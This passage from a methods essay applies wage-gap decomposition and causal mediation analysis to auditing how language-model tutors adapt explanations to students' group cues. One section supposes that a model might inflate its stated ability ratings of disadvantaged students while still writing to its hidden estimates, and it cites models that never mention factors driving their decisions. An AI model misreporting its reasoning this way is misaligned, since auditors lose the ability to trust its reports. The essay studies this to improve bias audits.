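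In one of the clearer cases, among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With women as the reference, the explained component was 2.1 points, which suggests that the men were sicker on arrival. With men as the reference, it was −0.7 points, which suggests that the men were slightly healthier, although this estimate was not distinguishable from zero. The sign changed because several of the measurements were associated with a higher risk of death among women but a lower risk among men.

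In an audit of explanations with a single measure of ability, the explained component changes sign when the reference group changes only if the model writes more complex text for higher-rated students in one group and simpler text for higher-rated students in the other, which seems unlikely. The unexplained component changes sign more easily, because the two groups' lines only have to cross somewhere between their mean ratings. In the worked example they cross at a rating of 3, well below both means. If the marginalised line were Y = 5.2 + 0.8M instead, they would cross at 6, and the unexplained component would be −0.1 with the privileged group as reference and 0.2 with the marginalised group. An auditor could then report either that marginalised students get slightly harder texts than equally rated privileged students or that they get slightly easier ones, and each statement would be correct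 at some level of ability.

More data would not prevent the reversal, because the lines would still cross. Quintero and colleagues prove that reversals can occur even when a researcher knows the true averages and slopes exactly. They advise analysts to always report the results for both reference groups.

Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, prefers to combine the two. We can switch from one group's line to the other's before or after switching from one group's characteristics to the other's, so Koh averages the results over both orders, as SHAP does. With straight lines, this gives the same result as using the average slope, so the worked example again gives 1.35 and 0.65.

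Quintero and colleagues object that averaging hides the cases that matter. With the crossing lines, the average of −0.1 and 0.2 is 0.05, which looks like equal treatment at every level of ability. The objection is weaker when both references give the same sign, as in the original example, where 0.65 is a fair summary of 0.5 and 0.8. Even then, an auditor can report all three figures with no drawback.

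Replacing the straight lines with a more flexible model does not solve the problem either, because even perfectly estimated components can still depend on the reference. In simulations, Koh found that machine-learning models recovered the components more accurately than linear regression when the true relation was curved, as it might well be if grade level stops rising beyond a certain ability.

### What there is to divide in a chatbot audit

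Economists studying wages work with data on workers whose qualifications already differ, whereas audits of language models usually hold qualifications equal by design. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), models scored 80 versions of each résumé that differed only in the applicant's Indian name, and scores did not differ overall by name. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models compared equally qualified candidates whose names, awards or affiliations signalled different races or genders.

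In a design of this kind, qualifications can't explain any of the gap. Suppose each student profile also stated an exam mark out of ten, with a mean of 6 in both groups. The difference in means is zero, so the explained component is zero whatever the slope. If the gap in grade level were 2.0, the formula would put all of it in the unexplained component, whichever group was the reference. The model might still rely heavily on marks, raising its text by a full grade for each extra mark. The explained component would be zero only because the researchers gave both groups the same mean mark.

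College is the closest thing to a qualification in the profiles that Gupta and colleagues wrote. They selected the profiles from roughly 5,000 possible combinations for each country and kept the values of each attribute approximately balanced. If an analyst treated college as a qualification and decomposed the income gap, any explained component would probably come from chance, such as slightly more of the high-income students attending elite colleges.

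The model, rather than the researchers, determines inferred ability, based on the whole profile, including the group cue. It may rate a rural student with a mark of 6 below an urban student with the same mark. The groups' average ratings can then differ even though their average marks are identical, and the decomposition can attribute part of the gap in explanation complexity to that difference. The explained component is zero if the group cue doesn't change the average ratings or if the ratings don't affect complexity.

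Using the model's own rating also affects the margin of error. Jann notes that most published decompositions had reported no standard errors, and that the usual formulas treated the characteristics as fixed. Treating them as fixed is reasonable for marks that an experimenter chose, but a model's ratings can vary between runs and between samples of profiles. Ignoring this variation mainly makes the explained component look too certain. A common remedy is the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly resample their data and recalculate the components. An audit with many explanations for each student should resample whole students rather than single explanations.

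Another approach is to let the stated qualifications differ between groups as they do in reality. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used US population surveys to build 60,884 résumés for five occupations. Education, years of experience, names and states of residence vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among American workers. Models including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each applicant from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then divided the effect of gender or race on the score into a part through education and experience, a part through name and state, and a direct part. Their method is a form of mediation analysis, not an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, but its results also depend on the order in which changes are made, and they also average over the two orders.

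The 120 evaluations covered different combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In 53, the score depended significantly on both the qualifications path and the path through name and state. The qualifications path alone accounted for the disparity in only 6. A balanced audit could not have found either result, because it gives every group the same qualifications.

Yu and colleagues found a puzzling direct effect in 49 of the 80 evaluations in which the résumé did not state the applicant's gender or race. They suggest that the models inferred gender or race from details such as names and education. But the effect of an inference from a name should count towards the path through names. Before estimating the effects, Yu and colleagues merged the values of variables with many categories, probably including first names. If so, the merged categories may lose some of the information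 in a name, and the effect of that information would appear as a direct effect.

A tutoring audit that followed this approach would draw students' marks from real exam results and estimate how much of the gap in explanations would arise in practice because students' records differ. A balanced audit instead gives the groups identical records and uses the model's own ratings to estimate how much of the gap is associated with what the model assumes about students. Yu and colleagues argue that inserting group cues by hand disrupts the realistic relations between attributes and makes causal analysis infeasible. That claim is too strong for the tutoring case, where the aim is to learn the effect of the cue itself and the mediator is a rating the model forms after reading the cue.

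In 6 of the 120 evaluations, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but had opposite signs, and they largely cancelled out, so the overall effect was not significant. The same could happen in explanations for disabled students. A model might rate these students as less able, which would lower the text's grade level by one, and also describe diagrams in long sentences, which would raise it by one. The audit would show no gap, while a decomposition would give components of 1 and −1. The decomposition is therefore worth running even when a gap is small or missing, as most of the caste gaps are.

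## When the explained part is a causal effect through inferred ability

In the worked example, the decomposition attributed 1.5 grades of a 2.0-grade gap to inferred ability and left 0.5 unexplained. To claim that the model writes more simply for marginalised students because it rates their ability lower, a researcher needs a definition of that effect and reasons to believe that the regression lines measure it, both of which come from mediation analysis.

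### Natural, controlled and interventional effects

The definitions use potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take under conditions that may never occur. Let M(g) be the inferred ability rating a student would get with group cue g, where 1 again stands for the privileged cue and 2 for the marginalised one. Let Y(g, m) be the grade level of the explanation if the cue were g and the inferred ability rating were m. A student gets an explanation at grade Y(1, M(1)) with the privileged cue and at grade Y(2, M(2)) with the marginalised one. The average difference between the two is the total effect of the cue, here 2.0 grades.

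To split this effect, Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, combines one cue with the mediator value that belongs to the other. For example, Y(1, M(2)) is the grade level for a student who has the privileged cue but the rating that the same student would have got with the marginalised cue. If the two regression lines correctly describe the model's behaviour, the four combinations have these averages:

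| Group cue | Inferred ability | Notation | Average grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | As with the privileged cue | Y(1, M(1)) | 11 |
| Privileged | As with the marginalised cue | Y(1, M(2)) | 9.5 |
| Marginalised | As with the privileged cue | Y(2, M(1)) | 10.2 |
| Marginalised | As with the marginalised cue | Y(2, M(2)) | 9 |

The *natural direct effect* is the change in the outcome when everything except the mediator responds to the cue. When the cue changes from marginalised to privileged, this effect is the average of Y(1, M(2)) − Y(2, M(2)), or 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 grades. The *natural indirect effect* is the change when only the mediator responds, which is the average of Y(2, M(1)) − Y(2, M(2)), or 10.2 − 9 = 1.2 grades.

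These two effects add up to only 1.7 grades because neither includes the interaction of 0.3. Each also has a second version that does include it. The direct effect is 11 − 10.2 = 0.8 with inferred ability at its privileged level, and the indirect effect is 11 − 9.5 = 1.5 with the privileged cue in place. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, show that the total effect is always the indirect effect under one cue plus the direct effect under the other. That gives 1.5 + 0.5 or 1.2 + 0.8, the same two pairs that came from the choice of reference group, so that choice has a causal meaning. Marginalised students would gain 1.2 grades if the model rated them as it rates privileged students, and privileged students would lose 1.5 if it rated them as it rates marginalised students. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the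 1.2, but many later papers use the same name for the 1.5, so readers have to check which version a paper reports.

The *controlled direct effect* is the average of Y(1, m) − Y(2, m), the effect of the group cue when everyone has the same inferred ability m, which the researcher chooses. In the example the effect is 0 at a rating of 3, 0.5 at 5.5 and 1.2 at 9. Pearl shows how it can differ from the natural direct effect using a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only while on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would take no aspirin without it, but it has a controlled direct effect if the patient takes aspirin in either case. Similarly, a model might favour privileged students only at ratings above 8. If it never rates marginalised students that high, the natural direct effect at their own ratings is zero, but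 a marginalised student who earned a 9 with excellent marks would still get a simpler text than a privileged student with the same rating.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding ability at a fixed value closes the ability route and leaves the direct route open.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people, because a researcher would have to observe the same person under both conditions. This is much easier with a language model, because a researcher can give it the same profile with each cue, in separate sessions, and record both ratings. It is still difficult to get the explanation the model would write if it saw one cue but used the rating it gave under the other. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) applies Pearl's definitions to generative models in which the mediator is an internal activation that researchers can replace directly.

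*Interventional effects* don't require matching two ratings of the same student. Instead, each student gets a rating drawn at random from those the model gives under one of the two cues. *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) explains that the interventional indirect effect compares the average outcomes under the two sets of draws while the cue is held fixed. With the privileged cue and the straight lines of the example, this effect is again 1.5 grades.

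However, this effect can be positive even when the cue affects no individual's text through the mediator. Suppose that the marginalised cue lowers ratings only for students at state colleges, and that the model adjusts its text to the rating only for students at elite colleges. Then no student gets a simpler text because of a lower rating. But if the ratings are drawn from both kinds of college together, some students at elite colleges receive the lowered ratings, and their texts become simpler. Drawing the ratings separately for each college would solve the problem here, because the researcher knows which college each student attends.

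### The mediation model behind a wage decomposition

Huber (2015) argues in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* that the usual decomposition methods amount to a "(probably too) simple model of mediation". Education, occupation and experience come after sex or ethnicity in a person's life and lie on the path from them to the wage, so an economist who includes them in the regression is treating them as mediators. The explained component measures their causal role only if nothing else affects both them and the wage. For example, a wealthy family might pay for a longer education and also find its children better-paid jobs. The estimated effect of education would then include part of the family's influence.

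Huber and Solovyeva (2020), in *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions*, formally state the conditions under which the explained component equals the indirect effect and the unexplained component equals the direct effect. Group membership must be as good as random, the mediators must be as good as random among people of the same group, and the outcome must be a linear function of the mediators. They use men as the reference group, which corresponds to the pair 1.5 and 0.5 in the worked example.

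They also applied five methods with different assumptions to the gender gap in American wages in 2000, and the sizes of the components varied. Controlling for background characteristics at birth changed little, although they had only a few such variables. Only people with jobs have wages, and correcting for this made both the total gap and the unexplained component larger. An audit avoids this problem because every student gets an explanation.

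They also found that the explained component was larger when they included people's work histories as well as their current jobs. Similarly, an auditor who asks a model for a single ability rating might underestimate the effect through inferred ability, because a more detailed set of ratings could capture more of what the model infers about the student.

### Explaining a gap and reducing it

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, interpret the explained component as how much a gap would shrink if someone changed the mediator, rather than what would happen if a person's race were different. A decomposition can estimate this reduction if researchers adjust for everything that affects both the mediator and the outcome, and if group membership does not change those shared causes later in life.

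Their data cover Black and white American men whose average wages differed by 41 log points. They estimate that equalising the two groups' scores on an armed forces aptitude test would close 66 percent of the gap, after adjusting for childhood income, poverty and the mother's education. Without adjusting for these shared causes the figure was 69 percent, so the adjustment made little difference. A standard mediation analysis, which equalises test scores only among men with similar childhoods, gives 65 percent, but of a smaller gap, the 30 log points that remain between such men. That amounts to 19 log points, compared with 27 for equalising scores between the two groups as a whole.

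In a balanced audit, these two ways of equalising the mediator give the same result, at least with linear models, because students with either cue have the same mix of colleges, locations and other attributes. They would give different results in an audit like Yu and colleagues', whose résumés reproduce the real association between race and education.

Didden distinguishes three questions about a gap. The first, a mediation question, is how group membership produces the gap. The second is how much of the gap caused by group membership would disappear if the mediators changed in a specified way. The third is how much of the observed gap would disappear, whatever caused it. Didden chose the third for a study of German wages because it requires the fewest assumptions and partly because it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a person's gender. Audits don't have that problem, and if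 they assign the cue at random, the second and third questions have the same answer because the cue causes the whole observed gap.

The German study covers 11,924 people in western Germany in 2017, where women in the sample earned 22.7 percent less per hour than men. Didden simulated several changes to ten mediators, including education, work experience and full-time employment. If women had the same job characteristics and work experience as men of the same age and education, the gap in log wages would shrink by 71.2 percent. If both sexes had the sample's overall mix of all ten mediators, it would shrink by 85.6 percent, but 59 percent of that reduction would come from lower wages for men. When Didden equalised one mediator at a time in this way, full-time employment reduced the gap most, by 29.8 percent, with nine tenths of the reduction coming from lower wages for men. When Didden changed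 a single mediator for women only, work experience reduced the gap most, by 26.5 percent.

Didden reports the gap in log wages as 8.9 percent, which is the difference of 0.26 divided by the men's average of 2.93. This number has little meaning, because it would change if wages were measured in cents. The percentage reductions would stay the same.

An auditor can get different answers in the same way. In the worked example, raising marginalised students' ratings to the privileged average would leave a gap of 0.8 grades, while lowering privileged students' ratings to the marginalised average would leave a gap of 0.5. A developer who looked only at the percentage reduction would prefer the second change, even though it narrows the gap by simplifying privileged students' texts and does nothing for marginalised students.

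### Random assignment of the cue

Whether an audit can estimate the natural effects depends mainly on *sequential ignorability*, the assumption that neither the group cue nor the mediator shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome. Imai and colleagues state it in two parts. Let G be the cue that a student actually has, let X be the other measured attributes of the profile, and let ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of":

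{Y(g′, m), M(g)} ⊥ G, given X

Y(g′, m) ⊥ M(g), given G = g and X

According to the first line, students with different cues do not differ in any other way that affects their ratings or texts. An audit meets this condition by design if the researchers assign the cue at random or, better, write each profile once with each cue. Gupta and colleagues come close to meeting it, although their income groups may still differ in other attributes by chance. Random assignment shows the effect of the cue as written, including the effect of everything the model associates with it.

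### Shared causes of inferred ability and wording

The second line requires that, among students with the same cue, whatever makes the model rate one higher than another doesn't affect the wording in any other way. Randomising the cue doesn't ensure this. Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a question of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters suspected that the second report would reduce tolerance of the Klan by making public order seem more important. They could randomise the reports but not the students' attitudes to public order. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, which would distort the estimated effect of concern for order on tolerance.

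In an audit, other details in the prompt can have the same role as political ideology. Mentioning an elite college may raise a student's rating and also lead the model to write in a more academic style. The subject of the student's question may also affect both. Fuentes and Mueller note that a model might treat questions about software engineering as more expert than questions about design, whoever asks them. Answers about software engineering may also need longer words.

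Researchers can control for these details because they wrote the prompts. They can compare explanations of the same problem and add college and location to the regression. The prompt contains all the information a model has about an invented student. This is a large advantage over wage studies, in which employers know things about workers that are missing from the data.

The model's inferences from the prompt are harder to control for. Along with ability, it may infer the student's level of English, age or interests. In Fuentes and Mueller's experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the internal expertise score was higher for adult users than for children. A model that infers a student is young may therefore lower its estimate of ability, and it may also choose shorter words simply because people write that way for children. If the profile doesn't state an age, the auditor has no age variable to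 put in the regression.

Small details may be enough to prompt such inferences. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently influenced models' responses on subjects such as medicine, law and salaries. An audit that includes messages in the students' own words would have to account for many such details.

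In principle, auditors could control for all of them by comparing only explanations written for identical prompts. But the model's ability ratings would then vary only because of randomness between runs. That may be too little variation to show how ratings affect the text, and the model's estimates of a student's English and ability might still rise and fall together across runs.

### An example with inferred English

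Suppose that the marginalised cue lowers inferred ability by 0.5 points and inferred English by 1 point, and that each point of either raises the explanation by one grade level. The gap is then 1.5 grade levels, and 0.5 of it, or one third, comes through inferred ability. Other prompt details also affect both estimates. For instance, a carefully written message might make a student seem better at both physics and English. Suppose that, as a result, among students with the same cue, inferred English is on average 0.5 points higher for each extra point of inferred ability.

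An auditor who measures only ability will find that the text becomes 1.5 grades more complex for each extra point of ability. One grade is due to ability itself and half a grade to the better English that tends to come with it. The explained component is this slope times the difference in ability, 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 grades, so the ability route appears to account for half of the gap instead of a third. The choice of reference group makes no difference, because the slope is the same in both groups. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because the slope would still be misleading, only more precisely estimated.

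The error can also go the other way. Suppose some students write in broken English but use a lot of technical vocabulary, so the model rates their physics higher and their English lower. If inferred English fell by 0.5 points for each extra point of inferred ability, the slope would be 0.5 and the apparent share of the ability route would be one sixth.

Asking the model to rate the student's English as well solves the problem in this example. A regression on both ratings gives each its correct slope of one grade per point, so ability accounts for 0.5 grades and English for 1. The auditor should report the two terms separately, because their sum would make the whole gap look explained, even though two thirds of it does not pass through the model's estimate of the student's physics ability.

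### Traits that the cue itself changes

Inferred English is an awkward control variable because the group cue changes it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that if the cue changes a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, natural effects generally can't be identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind wouldn't reveal their size. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains this result.

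Suppose that the model infers weak English from the student's Hindi-medium school, takes weak English as a sign of weak physics, and also shortens its sentences to suit a weak reader. The natural direct effect requires Y(1, M(2)), the text for the English-medium version of this student with the physics rating of the Hindi-medium version. The wording of this text has to reflect strong English, because the direct route responds to the new cue, but the rating has to reflect weak English, because it comes from the old one. To predict such a text, a researcher must know how the level of English inferred for a student under one cue relates to the level inferred for the same student under the other. The researcher cannot learn this, even from unlimited data, if each student appears with only one cue.

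Comparing only students with the same inferred English would not help, because the cue lowers the physics rating partly by lowering inferred English, and the comparison would remove that part of the ability route. Ignoring English would bring back the error of the previous example.

The difficulty disappears if an extra point of inferred ability adds the same number of grades at every level of inferred English. Didden attributes this result to Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele. The numerical example met the condition, but a real model might not. For example, it might add advanced physics in long sentences only when inferred English is high, which would make inferred ability matter more for those students.

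The statistician James Robins proposed a different condition, that the controlled direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. In an audit, this means the two groups' regression lines are parallel. Imai and colleagues quote critics who call this condition "very restrictive and unrealistic", and the first worked example violates it.

Unlike economists, auditors can also give the model both versions of each student's profile and ask it to rate ability and English each time. They can then use the regression to predict the text for any combination of these ratings, such as the English rating from one version with the ability rating from the other. This works only if they have measured every trait of this kind and the ratings hardly vary between runs.

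Assigning the ability level at random as well as the cue reveals the controlled direct effect at each level of ability, but this isn't enough to identify the natural effects. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, point out that even randomisation can't guarantee the second part of sequential ignorability, and *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) makes the same point about experiments that randomise both variables. To estimate the natural effects, a researcher also has to know how the model would have rated each student, and to assume that students whom it would have rated differently get similar texts when their assigned level is the same.

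### Overlap and the shape of the relation

Imai and colleagues also require overlap, which means that for every combination of the control variables, each ability rating must be possible with either cue. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can produce results without overlap because it extends a straight line beyond the data. Huber and Solovyeva explain that it relies on the relation being linear, whereas methods that drop this assumption need overlap instead.

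Suppose that a model rates every privileged student 6 or higher and every marginalised student 6 or lower. The average ratings could still be 7 and 5.5, and each line could fit its own group well. But the hypothetical average of 9.5 comes from extending the privileged line to ratings that no privileged student has. If the model never writes below grade 10 for privileged students, the correct figure is 10. The explained component would then be 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the unexplained component 1.0 instead of 0.5. The auditor could not detect this floor, because the privileged line reaches grade 10 at a rating of 6, the lowest that any privileged student has.

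A plot of the two groups' ratings would at least show that the overlap is missing. The auditor could then restrict the comparison to the range of ratings the groups share, or add exam marks to the profiles to spread the ratings out. Physics marks are a good choice because they probably affect inferred English or age less than most other details. Control variables make overlap harder to achieve. If the regression includes college and location, for example, there should be privileged and marginalised students with similar ratings at the same kind of college and in the same kind of place.

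Even with good overlap, the relation between ratings and grade level may be curved or depend on other attributes. Partly for this reason, Didden used a more flexible simulation method instead of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition for German wages. An auditor can plot grade level against inferred ability for each group to check for curvature before relying on a linear fit.

### What a sensitivity analysis could report

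Researchers can't test directly from data whether the second part of sequential ignorability holds, so Imai and colleagues consider a sensitivity analysis essential. It shows how the result would change if there were an unmeasured shared cause.

In the example with inferred English, the auditor observes a difference in ability of 0.5, a slope of 1.5 and a gap of 1.5 grades. Some of the slope may be due to a hidden trait that varies with inferred ability. This amount is the number of points by which the trait rises for each point of ability, multiplied by the number of grades that each point of the trait is worth. Subtracting it from 1.5 gives the true slope for ability:

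| Part of the slope due to a hidden trait | True slope for ability | Effect through ability, in grades | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Two thirds |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | One half |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | One third |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | One sixth |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | None |

The auditor could report that the ability route accounts for half of the gap if no hidden trait is involved, and for a third if inferred English has the strength assumed in the example. The ability route would account for none of the gap only if a hidden trait produced the entire slope. If the auditor were confident that the hidden part of the slope lies between −0.5 and 1.0, the ability route's share would lie between one sixth and two thirds. Reporting this range, although it is wide, would be more honest than reporting only the figure of one half.

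The auditor could check which rows of the table are plausible by asking the model to rate English, age and interests for a sample of the profiles. If adding these ratings to the regression hardly changes the slope for ability, a large hidden part becomes less likely, although some unmeasured trait could still matter more than the measured ones.

*Bounds on direct and indirect effects under treatment/mediator endogeneity and outcome attrition* (2020) applies a similar approach to the gender wage gap. It gives upper and lower limits for the direct and indirect effects among 6,658 Americans when some or all of the usual conditions fail. Such limits would suit an audit with only one ability rating per student, where the auditor has little basis for choosing any particular row.

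The method of Imai and colleagues covers only shared causes that the treatment does not affect. In an audit, these are the other details of the prompt, such as a carefully written message. The method does not cover a trait such as inferred English, which the cue changes and which in turn lowers the Hindi-medium student's ability rating. To account for such a trait, the auditor would also have to vary how much the effect of ability on the text depends on inferred English, and show how the ability share changes.

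## Experiments through the prompt: asking for the ability estimate and stating the student's ability

Every calculation so far assumes that the auditor has the model's rating of each student's ability. An auditor without access to the model's internals can ask the model for that rating. The auditor can also state the student's ability in the prompt, which leaves the model less to infer, and see how much of the gap remains.

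### When to ask for the rating

If the auditor asks for the rating just before the explanation, a model that has written "4 out of 10" may simplify more than it otherwise would, because that number is now part of the text it continues from. Asking just after the explanation avoids this, but the model may then give a rating that fits what it has just written.

Using a separate conversation for each request avoids both problems. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to compare models' stated probabilities with their decisions. They note that reporting a belief can influence what people do next, whereas a researcher can ask a model each question in a fresh conversation.

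A model asked to rate a student's ability may not form the same estimate each time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before. The rating a model gives in one conversation is therefore only a rough guide to the estimate behind its explanation in another.

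An auditor can check whether asking for the ability estimate changes the explanations by asking before only half of them. If the average gap is 2.0 grades without the question and 2.6 with it, asking has changed the behaviour under audit, and the ratings go with the changed behaviour. If the gap stays at 2.0, the auditor has less reason to avoid asking in the same conversation, where the rating should be closer to the estimate the model uses.

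### Whether the rating reflects what drives the explanation

A rating can serve as the mediator only if it tracks something that also affects the explanation. Smolin and Wilder tested this for stated probabilities in kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked each model sixteen questions about every case, some about probabilities and others about decisions, and estimated the single degree of belief that best accounted for the answers. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In weak models, it was a much poorer summary of those answers. The student audits used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, which are far less capable than GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder tested, so their ratings may be less informative.

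Yamin and colleagues ran a stricter test on medical diagnosis. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about whether a patient is ill, then also knowing its decision should not help predict the true diagnosis. The decision added some information in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset. Including the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5 percent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

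That test requires a true answer, which doesn't exist for invented students because they have no actual ability. Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't require one, so an auditor could adapt it. The model would rate the student's ability in physics, predict an exam mark and estimate the chance that the student could solve a given problem alone. If a single number accounted for all three answers and also predicted the grade level of the explanation, it would be a more credible measure of inferred ability than any one answer.

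A model's stated ratings of disadvantaged students may reflect its actual estimates less accurately than its stated medical probabilities do. Yamin and colleagues warn that training on human preferences could make stated probabilities systematically wrong. Suppose a model has learned not to disparage disadvantaged students, and adds a point to their stated ratings but still writes explanations to suit its original estimates. In the worked example, their mean rating would rise from 5.5 to 6.5. The explained component would fall from 1.5 grades to 0.5, and the unexplained component would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The auditor would then attribute most of the gap to direct treatment, although most of it came through inferred ability.

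Asking the model why it simplified is no more reliable. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but that the models do not mention in their reasoning. It found that language proficiency influenced loan decisions in this way in Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Gemma models. A tutor could likewise simplify because it assumes the student's English is weak, and never mention this.

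If a model doesn't mention a student's income when it explains its answer, income may have had a large effect or none. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added labels about the author to texts that models were judging. The author's age influenced the verdicts, but the models almost never mentioned it. They also never mentioned the author's gender, which had no systematic influence.

Even the steps a model writes out before answering may have little to do with the answer. Veldanda cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The dependence varied by task and was often weaker in larger models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) avoids relying on stated reasons by inferring from a model's choices which attribute affects them most, and comparing that with the attribute the model names. An auditor could do the same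 by varying students' marks and incomes and estimating how much each changes the text.

### Why the chosen difficulty level is a poor mediator

The difficulty level that a model chose for each student in the audits is a decision about how to treat that student. Gupta and colleagues call it a judgement of capability, but their prompt asks for the explanation "most appropriate for this student's background, experience, and prior knowledge". Anything that affects such decisions can therefore affect the chosen level, including direct treatment by group.

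Suppose a model rates a Hindi-medium student's physics as highly as other students' but treats the student's English as weak. It therefore chooses a level one step lower and writes one grade more simply. If each step in level goes with one extra grade of text within each group, the decomposition would put the whole one-grade gap in the explained component, even though none of the gap came from the model's estimate of the student's physics.

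In another version of the task, the model plays the student and chooses which explanation to receive. That choice may also depend on how confident or ambitious the model assumes such a student to be. It would be better to ask only about the student, for example what mark the student would get in a physics test.

### How random error looks like direct treatment

Even an honest rating contains some random error, which affects the two components unequally. Suppose the rating has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60 percent of the variance in ratings within each group reflects real differences in the model's estimates and the rest is noise.

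Random errors average out, so the groups' mean ratings stay at 7 and 5.5, but the regression slopes shrink. A slope is the covariance of rating and grade level divided by the variance of the rating, and noise increases the variance without adding to the covariance. The privileged group's slope falls from 1.0 to 0.6, so the explained component falls from 1.5 grades to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the unexplained component rises from 0.5 to 1.1. Direct treatment now seems to account for more than half of the gap, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

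Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, provide some evidence of how noisy such judgements can be. They gave GPT-4o the same questions five times and asked it to place the user at one of five levels of expertise or answer "unknown". Agreement between the runs was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model had only the question, so ratings based on a full student profile might be more stable.

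An auditor can estimate the reliability of the ratings by asking for each one twice and correlating the answers within each group. A correlation across both groups would be too high, because it includes the difference between their means. In this example, the correlation across both groups would be 0.70 if the groups are the same size and the real estimates have a variance of 1 within each. Dividing the uncorrected explained component of 0.9 by the within-group reliability of 0.6 gives the correct value of 1.5, but dividing by 0.70 gives only 1.28.

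Averaging several ratings of each student also reduces the error:

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Explained, in grades | Unexplained, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.59 |

The ratings must come from independent runs with some randomness. Gupta and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Repeating a question at that setting mostly repeats the answer, including any error caused by the question's wording. Varying the wording as well would expose more of the error. Averaging does not remove a systematic distortion, such as the extra point for disadvantaged students.

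### Stating the student's ability

The second method states the student's ability in the prompt, so it doesn't need a rating. The auditor writes each profile with the privileged cue and with the marginalised cue, then uses each version with no test score, with a low score and with a high score. Since the auditor assigns both the cue and the score, no hidden trait can influence which score a student has.

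Suppose that a score of 55 percent leads the model to rate every student 6, and a score of 90 percent leads it to rate every student 9. The two lines of the worked example then give these grade levels:

| Score in the prompt | Privileged | Marginalised | Gap | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9 | 2.0 | – |
| 55 percent | 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 90 percent | 13 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

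When the prompt states a score, the gap that remains is the controlled direct effect at that level of ability, provided the score fixes the model's estimate of ability. Political scientists, who use similar designs in survey experiments, call the part that disappears the *eliminated effect*. With the lower score, the eliminated effect is 1.4 of the 2.0 grades.

It is tempting to read the 1.4 as the effect through inferred ability, but that effect is 1.5 in this example when measured with the privileged cue in place. The eliminated effect also includes an interaction between the cue and ability:

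eliminated effect = indirect effect + (natural direct effect − controlled direct effect)

With a score of 55 percent this is 1.5 + (0.5 − 0.6) = 1.4, and with 90 percent it is 1.5 + (0.5 − 1.2) = 0.8. The higher score eliminates less because this model favours privileged students most when its estimate of their ability is high.

The difference between the eliminated effect and the indirect effect can be much larger. Suppose the same model rated both groups 8 when it had no score. The cue would have no effect through inferred ability, so the gap of 1.0 would be entirely direct. A very low score that brought every rating down to 3 would still close the gap, because the two lines cross at 3. The eliminated effect would then be 1.0 and the indirect effect zero.

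Using at least two scores helps detect this problem. If the gap is 0.6 with both a low and a high score, the direct effect probably doesn't depend much on ability, and the eliminated effect of 1.4 is a reasonable estimate of the indirect effect. Equal gaps don't prove this, because opposite interactions in different students could cancel out. If the gap differs between the scores, as in the table, the auditor should report it for each score and not present any of the eliminated effects as the indirect effect through ability.

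### Why the remaining gap may not be direct

Stating a student's score may not fully determine the model's estimate of their ability. The model might still rate a marginalised student lower than a privileged student with the same score, for example by treating the score as the result of luck or an easy test. The remaining gap in explanations would then include part of the effect of inferred ability.

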